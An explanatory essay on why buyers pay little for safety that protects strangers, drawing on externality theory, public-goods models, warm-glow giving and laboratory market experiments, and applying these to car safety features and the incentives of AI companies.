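# Why buyers pay little for safety when the harm falls on other people

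## The claim and the ideas behind it

People who buy a product usually buy some safety with it, which can protect them or somebody else. Cars offer both kinds. A curtain airbag drops along the side windows and cushions the heads of the people inside. In 2012 Volvo introduced an airbag for pedestrians on its V40 hatchback. When sensors in the front bumper detect that the car has hit a pedestrian, the bonnet lifts and a bag inflates over the lower part of the windscreen, where the pedestrian's head might otherwise land.

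Suppose a dealer offered a curtain airbag and a bonnet airbag as extras at the same price. The curtain airbag might save the buyer or the buyer's children. The bonnet airbag might save a stranger hit by the car, but the buyer would get little from it beyond a clearer conscience. If most customers buy only the curtain airbag, makers who follow demand will make cars safer for the people inside them but not for pedestrians.

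Artificial intelligence raises the issue because a firm that builds on a language model suffers when the model leaks its files, but the harm falls on strangers when somebody uses the same model to run a fraud or attack a hospital's network. Protection for those strangers depends largely on what AI companies choose to do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the largest of these companies weakened key safety commitments before governments had built a durable alternative, so it matters whether customers will pay for that protection.

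### The terms

A *private harm* falls on the buyer, while an *external harm* falls on a *third party*, someone who neither bought nor sold the product. The price doesn't include the external harm, which economists call a negative externality. Their standard example is pollution. Helbling explains in *What Are Externalities?* (2010) that a factory owner who weighs only direct costs and profits ignores the neighbors' medical bills. The private cost of production is lower than the social (total) cost, so the factory produces too much. People *internalize* a harm when they bear its cost themselves, by choice or because a law forces them to, and so consider it in their decisions.

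*Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would give up, in money or performance, to get a feature. It can be very small, though above zero, when the feature protects a stranger. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987), in *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, asked 785 consumers about injuries from insecticide. On average, respondents would pay $2,080 or $3,680 to prevent one pair of injuries in their own household, depending on which injuries the pair included. They would pay $5.01 or $9.06 to prevent a thousand such pairs in the rest of their state, and $1.72 or $2.39 to prevent a thousand elsewhere in the United States.

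If those sums are divided evenly among the injuries, people valued preventing an injury at home about 400,000 times as much as preventing one to a stranger in the same state. (The division may exaggerate the contrast, since people often name a similar small sum whether a cause would prevent ten injuries or ten thousand.) But about 415,000 people paying half a cent each would match the $2,080, and many states have millions of residents. When the researchers added up what everyone would pay for everyone else, the total exceeded the private value. So a population can value strangers' safety highly even if no single member would pay a noticeable sum for it in a shop.

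The insecticide figures are *stated preferences*, which are what people tell a researcher they would choose. *Revealed preferences* are what their actual choices show. Andersson (2005), in *Willingness to Pay for a Reduction in Road Mortality Risk*, compared prices on the Swedish car market and found that buyers pay more for cars with a lower risk of death. There is no such simple figure for the V40's pedestrian airbag, because Volvo made it standard on every version and buyers could not accept or refuse it separately.

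A *safety rating* is a published score or grade that lets buyers compare how safe products are. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has rated new cars since 1978, and its program gives stars for crash tests and checkmarks for driver-assistance features that pass. The ratings have focused largely on people inside the vehicle, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). Between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among vehicle occupants fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388. These trends show how far safety inside and outside the car can diverge, but they do not prove that the ratings led carmakers to focus on occupants, because many other things affect who dies on the road. The 2024 notice added a checkmark for cars that score at least 60 percent in pedestrian impact tests. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice*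 (2025) delayed that checkmark by a year, to 2027 models, after carmakers asked for more time.

AI companies get safety grades too, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The index grades nine companies in several domains. In the July 2026 edition, the highest grade for current harms was a B-, and the highest for existential safety, which concerns threats to human survival, was a D+. The question here is whether a customer would change supplier over that D+.

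### The argument in steps

The argument that most customers would not runs as follows.

1. A safety rating gives buyers information about how safe each product is.
2. Buyers act mainly on information about harm to themselves and the people close to them.
3. Some harms fall on third parties.
4. So a rating of those harms moves demand little, and makers earn little by improving their score.

Step 1 requires more of a rating than it may seem to. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) argue that disclosure works only if buyers see the information, understand it and use it in their choice, and companies then notice the changed choices and respond by reducing the risk. They judge that some simple formats, such as hygiene grades for restaurants, have worked very well. Winston (2008), reviewing an earlier book by the same three scholars, found no persuasive evidence that any such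 disclosure policy had been effective.

If Winston is right, ratings also fail when the harm falls on the buyer, so who bears the harm explains little. The argument therefore needs at least one case where a rating of harm to the buyer changed a market. One possible case is the checkmark NHTSA introduced in 2011 for forward collision warning. About 6 percent of vehicles had a warning good enough to earn it that year, and 92 percent did in 2023. The agency credits the checkmark for the increase, but electronics also improved over those years, and the figures alone cannot separate the two causes.

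The argument depends most on step 2, the claim that buyers act mainly on harm to themselves. This only requires that buyers' willingness to pay for strangers' safety be too small to change what sells. The stronger claim that people care about nobody else is false. *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2009) reports a Swedish survey in which people were willing to pay for a device that would protect a relative or friend outside their household. Whether goodwill toward strangers is enough to change what sells depends on the safeguard. If protecting strangers adds a dollar to the price, buyers need only a little goodwill to accept it. They need much more if it makes the product slower or stops it from doing jobs they want done.

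Step 3 distinguishes harm to buyers from harm to third parties, but the law can change which harms buyers bear. When a court orders a buyer to compensate an injured stranger, an external harm becomes a private one, and a careful buyer will then want the safeguard out of self-interest. The law has not settled this division for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the companies that develop the systems or the consumers who buy them should be responsible when something goes wrong.

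The conclusion also covers only a rating's effect on buyers, and ratings can work in other ways. Weil and colleagues point to chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had reacted. Managers may fear regulators, journalists or their own staff more than lost sales, so a low grade could change a company's conduct even if no customers leave.

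### Three reasons a rating may fail

When a safety rating doesn't change sales, buyers may not know about the harm, may not care about it, or may care but think that one purchase makes no difference. Sales figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would be the same in all three cases.

An uninformed buyer has missed the rating or could not understand it. Carmakers made a similar complaint about NHTSA's pedestrian checkmark, arguing that a pass-or-fail mark doesn't let consumers tell better protection from worse. The argument here leaves out ignorance because a clearer label can fix it, and because it makes ratings less effective whether the harm falls on the buyer or on others. The argument relies instead on indifference and a sense of futility, which would persist even with a perfect label.

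People can be unwilling to pay for other people's safety and still think that protecting them is right. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that put dilemmas about self-driving cars to Americans. In one, 76 percent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, respondents imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for a car that minimized deaths, even by sacrificing its passengers. Respondents still thought the second car was a good one for other people to own. This is an extreme case, because the buyer could die to protect strangers, so it doesn't show how people would treat a safeguard that costs fifty dollars. But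 it does show that people can understand exactly what a product does, approve of it, and still be reluctant to buy it.

Philosophers have a body of work on this sense of futility. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, illustrates it with a case from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. If everyone pours, the men get relief, but any one pint gives each man only one extra drop, too little to feel. So a person can care a great deal about the men and still see no point in giving up the pint.

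In principle, an experimenter could tell the three explanations apart. The experimenter would first explain the harm fully, and a buyer who then switches products had been ignorant of it. If the buyer doesn't switch, the experimenter would make this one purchase determine whether a stranger gets hurt. A buyer who switches then had felt powerless, and one who still doesn't switch values the stranger's safety less than the cost of protecting it.

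### Who bears the harm, and whether one purchase changes it

External harm, which falls on people other than the buyer, is distinct from futility, which means that one buyer cannot affect the harm. Whether a harm falls on the buyer or on others, one buyer may or may not be able to affect it.

| | One purchase changes the harm | One purchase changes it little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm falls on the buyer** | Head injury in a car without curtain airbags | Smog in the buyer's own city |
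| **The harm falls on others** | Head injury to a pedestrian whom the buyer's car hits | Bad conditions at a factory that makes millions of T-shirts |

A pedestrian airbag protects only strangers, but the buyer fully decides whether their own car has one, so a customer who turns it down cannot say that one purchase makes no difference. Smog harms the buyer too, but one car barely changes the air. Even a perfectly selfish driver who wants clean air may therefore still buy the dirtier car, which is why economists treat clean air as a public good. A worldwide catastrophe caused by AI would resemble smog in this respect, because the buyer would be among the victims and canceling one subscription would hardly change the odds.

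Philosophers dispute how often one purchase changes nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, sets out the best-known reply to the claim that a single purchase makes no difference, which Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have defended. Suppose Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut that spares 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is 25 birds a year, exactly what that person would have eaten.

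Budolfson answers with the example of a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbor have the rest cheaply as stove fuel. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One extra sale has almost no chance of crossing that threshold, so its expected effect is far below one shirt. The multiplication works for a buyer who has no idea where the threshold lies, but not when sales are known to be well away from it. By the same logic, a government or large company that buys for a hundred thousand users could cross a threshold alone.

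Price changes also weaken the effect of a purchase. In Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi's *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (2024), a buyer who cuts back lowers the price very slightly, and everyone else then buys slightly more. Each person's increase is tiny, but together they offset part of the original cut. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to price, buying one unit less reduces total output by only half a unit.

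Demand depends on what buyers believe about the effect of their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers about goods such as fuel, meat and clothing. Some 38 percent thought that a change in their own consumption would change the total by less than that amount, many of them because they saw themselves as too small to count. But 54 percent expected the total to change by the same amount. So a belief that their choices are futile can explain the behavior of a large minority of buyers at most. Those in the majority who pass over the cleaner product must do so out of ignorance, because of the price or because they don't care enough.

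### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory works out what follows if buyers have certain motives. It cannot establish how strong the motives are.

A survey can keep the injury the same and change only the victim, but respondents don't spend any money. Consumer Reports (2023) found that nearly three-quarters of Americans would prefer pedestrian detection in their next vehicle. That doesn't show they would pay for it, and a driver may want the feature to avoid a dented car and a lawsuit.

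Small changes in what a survey describes can also produce or remove a result. Andersson and Lindberg found that people would pay significantly less for a public road safety program than for a private device, as Johannesson, Johansson and O'Conor (1996) had found in *The Value of Private Safety versus the Value of Public Safety*. But the public program also protected the respondent and was a different thing from the device, so the gap may not reflect indifference to strangers. *Willingness to pay for private and public traffic safety improvements* (2024) reports that the gap disappeared in a survey of 1,022 Swedes who priced the same phone app, either bought privately or financed by a tax.

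Laboratory markets use real money, and the experimenter can make a single purchase decide whether a third party loses out, so buyers cannot assume that their choice makes no difference. In such a market, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) found in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* that many consumers and firms persistently avoided harming others. However, the sums are small, and the harm is usually described explicitly on the screen, which seldom happens in a shop.

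Sales and prices record choices people made with their own money, but a product combines many features, and someone who bought a Volvo V40 may have wanted its seats rather than its protection for pedestrians. Contracts and court cases show who ended up paying for a harm and what each side bargained over. They are weaker evidence of what buyers wanted. If a contract for an AI system has no clause to protect strangers, the customer may never have asked for one, or the seller may have refused.

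## What economic theory predicts

The economic idea of external harm goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou describes a seller whose service to a customer also helps or hurts other people. It isn't practical to charge the people who are helped or to make the seller compensate those who are hurt. A lighthouse guides ships whose owners pay no toll. Factory smoke makes a whole town spend more on washing, cleaning and artificial light. A lamp at the door of a private house lights the street as well as the owner's steps.

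Buyer and seller cannot solve the problem of harm to other people by rewriting their contract. Pigou contrasts factory smoke with a farm lease that gives the tenant no reward for improving the land. The landlord and tenant can add a compensation clause, but the townspeople who breathe the smoke have no contract with the factory or its customers. Pigou therefore looked to the state, which can tax the harm or subsidize its prevention.

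Suppose a safer version of a product costs $5 more. If it saves the buyer $8 in expected harm (the size of each possible loss times its probability), even a selfish person buys it. If it instead saves strangers $100 and the buyer nothing, buying it leaves society $95 better off but the buyer $5 worse off. The buyer then chooses it only if a stranger's loss of a dollar matters to them at least as much as losing 5 cents of their own. That threshold would fall to 2 cents if the safer version also saved the buyer $3.

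The insecticide survey by Viscusi and colleagues implied that buyers give a stranger in the same state a weight of only about one 400,000th, far below the required five cents on the dollar. That estimate is probably too low, but theory can't supply a better one because it only determines how much concern a purchase requires, not how much buyers have.

A buyer who values each dollar of benefit to others at 5 cents still ignores 95 percent of that benefit. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) works out how large a subsidy a government should offer when buyers already care about other people. In one version of the model, where all buyers are equally moral, the ideal subsidy shrinks by the share of the benefit to others that buyers already take into account. If that share is 5 percent, the ideal subsidy is still 95 percent of what it would be if buyers were selfish.

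### Why people who care leave the cost to each other

Safety for strangers has the features of a public good, which Morgan and Tumlinson (2019), in *Corporate Provision of Public Goods*, describe as nonrivalrous and nonexcludable. One person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. If a safeguard stops criminals from using an AI model to attack hospitals, everyone who wanted hospitals to be safe gets what they wanted, whether or not they paid, so each of them would rather someone else paid for the safeguard.

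*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market in which some buyers care about a public good and the rest are neutral. Any firm can enter and decide how much of the public good to supply with each unit it sells. Rivals undercut any firm that charges more than its costs, so two products survive. These are a basic version with no public good and an ethical version whose price is higher by exactly the cost of the public good supplied with it.

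This answers economists who had argued that firms under intense competition can't afford to be ethical. They can, because caring customers pay the extra cost and neutral customers lose nothing. The trouble is how little the ethical firms supply. A caring buyer compares the cost of one more unit of the public good, α, with their own satisfaction from it, f′(G), where G is the total that everyone supplies. Firms therefore add to the ethical product only until

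f′(G) = α.

One more unit would please all *n* caring buyers, though, so the ideal is to continue until

*n* × f′(G) = α.

Buyers get less satisfaction from each further unit of safety as the total rises, so the market provides too little. It provides exactly as much as the same people would by giving to charity separately.

The shortfall can be enormous. If doubling the total halves the value of another unit, then with 1,000 caring buyers the ideal total is 1,000 times what the market supplies. The number of caring buyers doesn't appear in the first equation, so a market with a million of them supplies no more than a market with a thousand, and each buyer pays for less. The ideal total also counts only buyers' satisfaction. The model doesn't include victims who aren't buyers, and counting what they would gain from being safe would widen the gap.

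Makers can't easily solve this problem by agreeing to a higher standard. Besley and Ghatak show that a higher standard could make all the buyers who care about the public good better off, but a rival could then attract all of them with a slightly lower standard at a slightly lower price. Each buyer would accept the cheaper offer because the others would still supply nearly all of the public good.

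In the model, a trustworthy rating could also make safety for others cheaper by improving inspection, and buyers would then choose more of it. A firm may charge for safety and secretly leave it out. To stay honest, it needs a profit margin that it would lose if caught, and buyers have to pay that margin. If the firm values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching a cheat each year, buyers must pay about $2.11 for every dollar of safety. If the chance is nine in ten, they pay about $1.12. Even if inspectors caught every cheat, the price would fall only to about $1.11, because a cheat would still keep one year's gain. At that price, buyers would purchase slightly less safety than they would have given voluntarily at a price of one dollar.

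### How the market shrinks one purchase

Besley and Ghatak assume that firms can supply any amount at the same unit cost. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a second problem that arises when extra output costs more to make. When one buyer cuts back, the price falls, which leads others to buy more. This effect persists even in a large market, where one person hardly moves the price, because the number of people who respond grows as fast as the change in price shrinks. With a million other buyers, the price falls by about a millionth as much as it would with one, but a million people respond.

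The share of the original cut that remains depends on how strongly producers and other buyers respond to price. It equals the producers' response divided by the sum of the two responses. If a $1 price drop would lead producers to make three fewer units and other buyers to buy one more, three quarters of the cut remains. If the two responses are equal, half remains, so the safer product that costs $5 more prevents $50 of harm to strangers instead of $100, and a buyer must value strangers' losses at 10 cents on the dollar to want it.

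Feedback is weak when makers can easily expand or cut production, and strong when they are short of capacity. Either case could apply to AI. A developer can copy a software safeguard to every customer at almost no cost, but if a developer is short of chips, any capacity one customer gives up may go straight to another. The model also assumes many small suppliers, but only a few companies sell the leading AI systems, and Kaufmann and colleagues expect the logic to differ where firms have market power.

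Kaufmann and colleagues show that buyers in a market can fully internalize a harm and still cause too much of it, contrary to what economists usually assume. Suppose that a ton of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage and that every buyer is willing to give up $200 to prevent it. When one buyer uses less fuel, the price falls and others buy more. If this offsets half of any cut, giving up a ton's worth of fuel prevents only half a ton of emissions, so buyers will sacrifice only $100 to do it. They burn too much even though they all care exactly as much as they should. People who raised their own cattle on their own land would not have this problem, because eating less beef would not make beef cheaper for anybody else.

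Even buyers who care about pollution may choose between a clean and a dirty product on price alone. Suppose the two are equally useful and a buyer expects everyone else to take whichever is cheaper. If this buyer switches to the clean one, its price rises slightly and somebody else moves to the dirty one. Total pollution stays the same, so the buyer may as well choose by price too. Everyone then behaves as if they were selfish, the two products sell at the same price, and nobody has a reason to develop a cleaner one. This is the only stable outcome if the products differ only slightly in the harm they do, but if they differ a lot, there can be another in which people who care enough pay extra for the clean product.

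In the first outcome, every buyer might be willing to pay for a real reduction in harm, but an observer would probably conclude that they don't care. Sales therefore put a lower limit on buyers' concern and may be a poor measure of its true size. The result also suggests that buyers might pay no premium for an AI system rated half a grade higher, even if they take the rating seriously.

Whether real buyers reason this way depends partly on how much effect they think their choices have. Of the 38 percent in the researchers' survey who expected their own choices to have a reduced effect, most expected no effect at all. The average across all respondents was an expectation that about 28 percent of their change would disappear. A buyer with that average belief would need a weight of about 7 cents on the dollar to buy the $5 safeguard, not much more than the 5 cents needed by a buyer who expects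 the full effect. But a buyer who expects no effect won't buy it for its results, however much they care about other people.

The researchers also asked people what they would pay to reduce their own contribution to carbon emissions, waste, animal suffering or low wages. About 86 percent said they would pay something if the reduction lowered the worldwide total. The median was $50 for a ton of carbon dioxide. When the reduction would leave the total unchanged, half of all respondents said they would pay nothing. Nobody actually had to pay, so the dollar amounts may be too high. The difference between the two sets of answers is more informative, and it suggests that many people want their money to reduce the total harm.

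### Paying for the feeling of having helped

In that survey, 19 percent of respondents would pay just as much for a reduction that changed nothing. They may have been following a principle or seeking what economists call a warm glow. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that people give partly because they care about the result and partly because giving feels good. Social pressure and guilt can also lead people to give, whatever the result. Donors who want a warm glow have to give their own money, even where a purely altruistic donor would be happy for someone else to pay.

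Andreoni proposed a second motive for giving to explain why so many Americans donate to National Public Radio and the American Red Cross. If people cared only about results, the fraction who contribute to a public good would shrink toward zero as the population grew.

Warm glow would get around both problems above. It doesn't depend on what other buyers do, so market feedback can't weaken it, and it gives nobody a reason to wait for others to pay. Besley and Ghatak add it to their model and report essentially the same results, with caring buyers still choosing one ethical product and firms still selling it at cost. But the amount of safety bought can change a great deal, because a million buyers who each want their own warm glow will together pay for about a thousand times as much safety as a thousand such buyers. In a market as large as the one for AI, the strength of this motive therefore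 matters more than almost anything else in the theory.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) tried to measure how much of giving comes from altruism and how much from warm glow. The researchers paired each participant with a child whose home had extensive fire damage. The participant could donate money for the Red Cross to buy the child books, and the only other donors were the experimenters. The researchers worked out what would happen if they took a dollar from the participant and gave it to the child's fund themselves. A pure altruist should cut their gift by the full dollar, since the child ends up with the same amount. Someone who wants a warm glow should cut it by less.

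When the experimenters gave little, participants cut their gifts by 97 cents per dollar, almost exactly what pure altruism implies. When the experimenters gave a lot, participants cut their gifts by 82 cents per dollar. The researchers estimated that warm glow was, on average, less than a twentieth as strong as altruism, and only 9 percent of participants seemed to act from warm glow alone.

The experiment suggests that warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving, may be a weak motive for paying for safeguards. However, each charity in the experiment had only two donors, so a gift plainly made a difference. In the standard theory, as others give more, altruism gives a person less reason to give another dollar, until warm glow is the only motive left. A customer of a large AI company is much closer to that situation than the donors were, but the experiment didn't test a crowd of millions.

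People who pay for safety because it gives them a warm glow have little reason to check how much harm they prevent, so a safeguard that does almost nothing might sell as well as one that works.

### When the buyer is also a victim

The worst AI disasters would also harm the customers. One argument is therefore that the harm isn't really external when a system could kill everyone, and that even selfish buyers and developers should want to prevent it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, agree that a company won't treat a disaster as external if it would hurt the company or its customers. But they add that the company may still give it too little weight.

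Suppose that each purchase of a riskier AI system, in place of a safer one, adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, and that a life is worth $10 million. The buyer's own expected loss is a thousandth of a cent, while everyone else's combined is about $80,000. If the safer system costs $5 more, a selfish buyer will turn it down, even though they would also die in the disaster.

A buyer who cares even slightly about strangers should pay the $5, because it is worth it to anyone who gives other people's losses at least one sixteen-thousandth of the weight they give their own. Even the tiny weight implied by the insecticide survey would make the safer system worth about 20 cents more to a buyer. The size of the catastrophe could greatly increase a mildly generous buyer's demand for safety, though it has no effect on a selfish buyer's.

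All of this assumes that the buyer believes the figures, but nobody can measure a chance of one in a trillion. If the buyer thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller, everyone else's expected loss falls to $80, and the required weight rises to about 6 cents on the dollar. Many people would round such a chance down to zero. Others might assume that another customer would take their place, so the danger would stay the same. Theory alone can't settle whether buyers would pay to prevent a shared catastrophe, because the answer can change from a clear yes to a clear no depending on beliefs that no one can check.

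*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favors markets, describes how they can fail. Customers may all prefer a town with quieter bakeries, but each buys the cheaper bread because one loaf hardly affects the noise. AI companies and their workers could likewise keep racing toward a superintelligent system even if all of them saw that it might kill everyone.

A chief executive controls far more of the outcome than a worker does, and so has a selfish reason to slow down. If the executive's life is also worth $10 million, a decision that adds one percentage point to their risk of dying carries an expected loss of $100,000. That is ten billion times the customer's loss, but someone who stands to make a fortune might still accept it.

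### Why one person can vote for a rule and not buy by it

Now suppose that a billion people each buy the riskier system once a year. Together, their purchases add a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, which costs each of them $10,000 in expected harm. A law that made everyone buy the safer system would cost each person $5. A purely selfish person should support that law, but should buy the riskier system as long as there is no such law.

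The law is worth supporting even though one vote rarely decides anything, because the small chance of casting the deciding vote reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit in the same proportion. The voter pays the $5 only if the law passes, and then everybody else pays too. A shopper, by contrast, pays the $5 for certain and gets only one purchase's worth of safety in return.

Companies, like laws, can bind people to a joint decision. Morgan and Tumlinson study shareholders who care about clean air as well as profit. A shareholder who gives up a dollar alone gets a dollar's worth of cleaner air. If the manager spends a dollar from each of a thousand shareholders on cleaner air, each of them gets a thousand dollars' worth. The shareholders are therefore happier with a manager who spends some of their profits this way, even though they end up with less money.

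A binding rule can still produce the wrong amount of safety. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a weak minimum standard leaves total safety unchanged, because ethical firms cut back by as much as the other firms add. A strong enough standard can reach the ideal level, provided that neutral customers still buy the product at its higher price. Majority voting on what the government itself should supply can also lead to too little or too much. The government supplies nothing if caring people are in the minority, but if they are in the majority, they vote for too much because neutral taxpayers share the bill. Oversupply is less of a concern when the safety spending is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill the neutral taxpayers as well.

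People who tell pollsters they want strict AI laws but subscribe to the cheapest chatbot may be hypocrites, or they may be willing to pay for safety as long as everyone else has to.

### When markets fail to make AI safe

Askell and colleagues start with why markets often make products safe. If companies and customers both know how dangerous products are, and customers prefer safer ones, a dangerous product sells for less or doesn't sell. It may also damage its maker's reputation and lead to lawsuits or new regulation. They argue that several of these mechanisms are weak for AI.

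Customers can't inspect a complex neural network to see whether it is safe, any more than passengers can inspect the software that flies their plane. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if the first failure could be catastrophic. The developers may not know whether a system is safe either, and an overconfident company will test too little. Safety ratings, and the testing behind them, could help with both problems.

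Better information does much less when the victims aren't the customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess people awaiting trial. If it is biased, the accused suffer, while the public body that bought it may notice nothing. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so spread out that it is hard to hold any one company responsible. Others would cost more than the company has, and it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay. Harm may also fall on future generations, who can't punish a company that exists today.

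Competition can then make matters worse. If one company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to keep up. They may all launch in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

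Their argument depends on AI companies gaining at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they acknowledge that latecomers often do better. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless reaches much the same conclusion seven years later. It argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI that helps people make sexual images of someone without their consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

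*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a more hopeful model. An AI provider sells access to firms that build on its system. An unsafe system costs those firms money, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the firms generally strengthens that reason. The model assumes that the firms are much alike, and its main result requires that the harm cost them money. A bank that has to compensate customers for its chatbot's mistakes will pay for a more accurate system. If a criminal uses the same system to defraud strangers, the bank's costs don't change, so the provider can't charge the bank more for preventing the fraud.

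## Laboratory markets in which a purchase harms someone else

The bank in that example won't pay to prevent fraud against strangers because the model assumes it cares only about its own costs. To find out whether real buyers are like that, Bartling and colleagues set up small markets at the University of Zurich in which people could pay to spare a stranger a loss but got nothing in return.

### The Zurich market

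Each market had sixteen people, mainly students. Six were sellers, five were buyers, and five were third parties, who made no decisions. Everyone started each round with 100 points, and 10 points were worth 2.50 Swiss francs. Each market ran for 24 rounds of three steps each.

1. Each seller offered one product, either harmless or harmful, and set its price. The harmless product cost the seller 10 points to make and the harmful one cost nothing.
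2. Buyers entered one at a time in random order, saw the offers that were left, and bought one product or none. Both kinds were worth 50 points to the buyer.
3. Each buyer's choice determined what happened to one third party. If the buyer had taken the harmful product, that person lost 60 points, or 15 francs.

The experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen round. Participants couldn't recognize each other from round to round, so nobody could earn a reputation for kindness.

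A harmful product gave its buyer and seller 50 points to share but took 60 from someone else, while a harmless one gave them 40. If everyone were selfish, buyers would take the cheapest offer, competition would drive the price of the harmful product to zero, and no harmless product would sell.

Of the products sold, 44 percent were harmless. The share was 50 percent in the first three rounds and then stayed between 42 and 46 percent. The price premium for harmless products rose from 2.7 points in the first six rounds to 4.8 points in the last six, when buyers and sellers were splitting the extra cost of 10 points about equally.

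The researchers estimated from the purchases that buyers, on average, valued a dollar lost by a stranger at about 9 cents of their own money. At that rate, a buyer would pay about 5 points to spare the stranger a loss of 60, which is close to the premium in the last rounds. Buyers would have had to value the stranger's dollar at about 17 cents to pay the whole extra cost of the harmless product, so the product depended partly on sellers who accepted a lower profit.

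Still, 9 cents on the dollar is about 35,000 times the weight implied by the insecticide survey. One likely reason is that each buyer in Zurich decided what happened to one person, while survey respondents answered questions about a thousand pairs of injuries across a state.

Buyers varied widely around the average. In the second half of the experiment, 29 percent of buyers took the harmless product every time they had a choice, 23 percent never did, and the rest bought some of each.

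Adding two sellers lowered prices but didn't drive out the harmless product. Its share rose to 54 percent, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that lower prices left buyers with more to spend on other people. *Consumer Social Responsibility* (Pigors and Rockenbach, 2015) found that socially responsible production raised suppliers' profits when suppliers competed, as long as the price wasn't too high, but lowered a monopolist's profit. Competition can therefore help customers who care about harm to others, because it lets them switch sellers.

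The Zurich results show that some buyers pay for strangers' safety. They also suggest that buyers pay enough to change what sells, at least when preventing 60 points of harm costs only 10.

### The same market in Shanghai

Bartling and colleagues then ran the experiment at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, where only 16 percent of the products sold were harmless. In a later repetition, the share was 15 percent in Shanghai and about 50 percent in Zurich. Bartling said in an interview with GDI (2015), a Swiss research institute, that the Shanghai students were willing to pay much less to avoid harming the third party.

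The Shanghai students were not more selfish in general. When Bartling and colleagues gave other participants the same choices as plain divisions of points among three people, with no mention of prices, products or buying, they found no difference between the two countries in concern for others. Bartling suspects that people in China, where the market economy is younger, have different norms for market behavior, but he calls this a conjecture. Students at one university also can't represent a whole country. Still, the comparison shows that two groups can be equally generous when they divide money and behave very differently when they shop. A company's purchasing staff may have their own norms too, so an experiment with consumers may not predict what the staff will pay for.

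### Mice, money and repetition

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to show that markets weaken people's morals. Participants in Bonn could take money and let a laboratory mouse die, or give up the money and save it. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, participants first watched a video of how the mouse would be killed. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed.

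When people decided alone, 45.9 percent agreed to let a mouse die in exchange for 10 euros. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the results support the opposite conclusion. Shoppers usually decide alone whether to pay a fixed price and rarely haggle over a known sum, so the people who decided alone were the ones in a normal market. Breyer and Weimann also point out that about the same share of mice died either way, 45.9 percent when people decided alone and 47.7 percent when they bargained.

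Falk and Szech answered the point about deaths by arguing that a deal needs two willing people. If bargainers had the same scruples as people deciding alone, they reasoned, only about 21 percent of the mice would have died (45.9 percent of 45.9 percent). But this calculation assumes that both people must be willing to accept 10 euros. Breyer and Weimann reply that somebody who would take 4 euros can make a deal with somebody who insists on 16.

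In Falk and Szech's experiment, people who decided alone did so once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied bargaining and repetition separately. Participants could take up to 20 francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some bargained and others decided alone, either once or ten times. The researchers reproduced the original difference but found that repetition, not the market, had caused it. Falk and Szech had also classified each bargainer by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so accepting a low price once in ten rounds was enough to count as willing.

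Repetition matters for products that people buy regularly, such as monthly subscriptions, but the buyers in Zurich did not become less willing to avoid harm over 24 rounds. They could buy a product without hurting anyone, whereas the bargainers in the Bonn mouse experiment could save the mouse only by making no deal.

Markets may still weaken concern for others a little. When Bartling and colleagues gave people outside a market the same choices the Zurich buyers had faced, they chose the harmless option 54 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the market. Buyers in both countries showed less concern for others than people making the same kind of choice outside a market.

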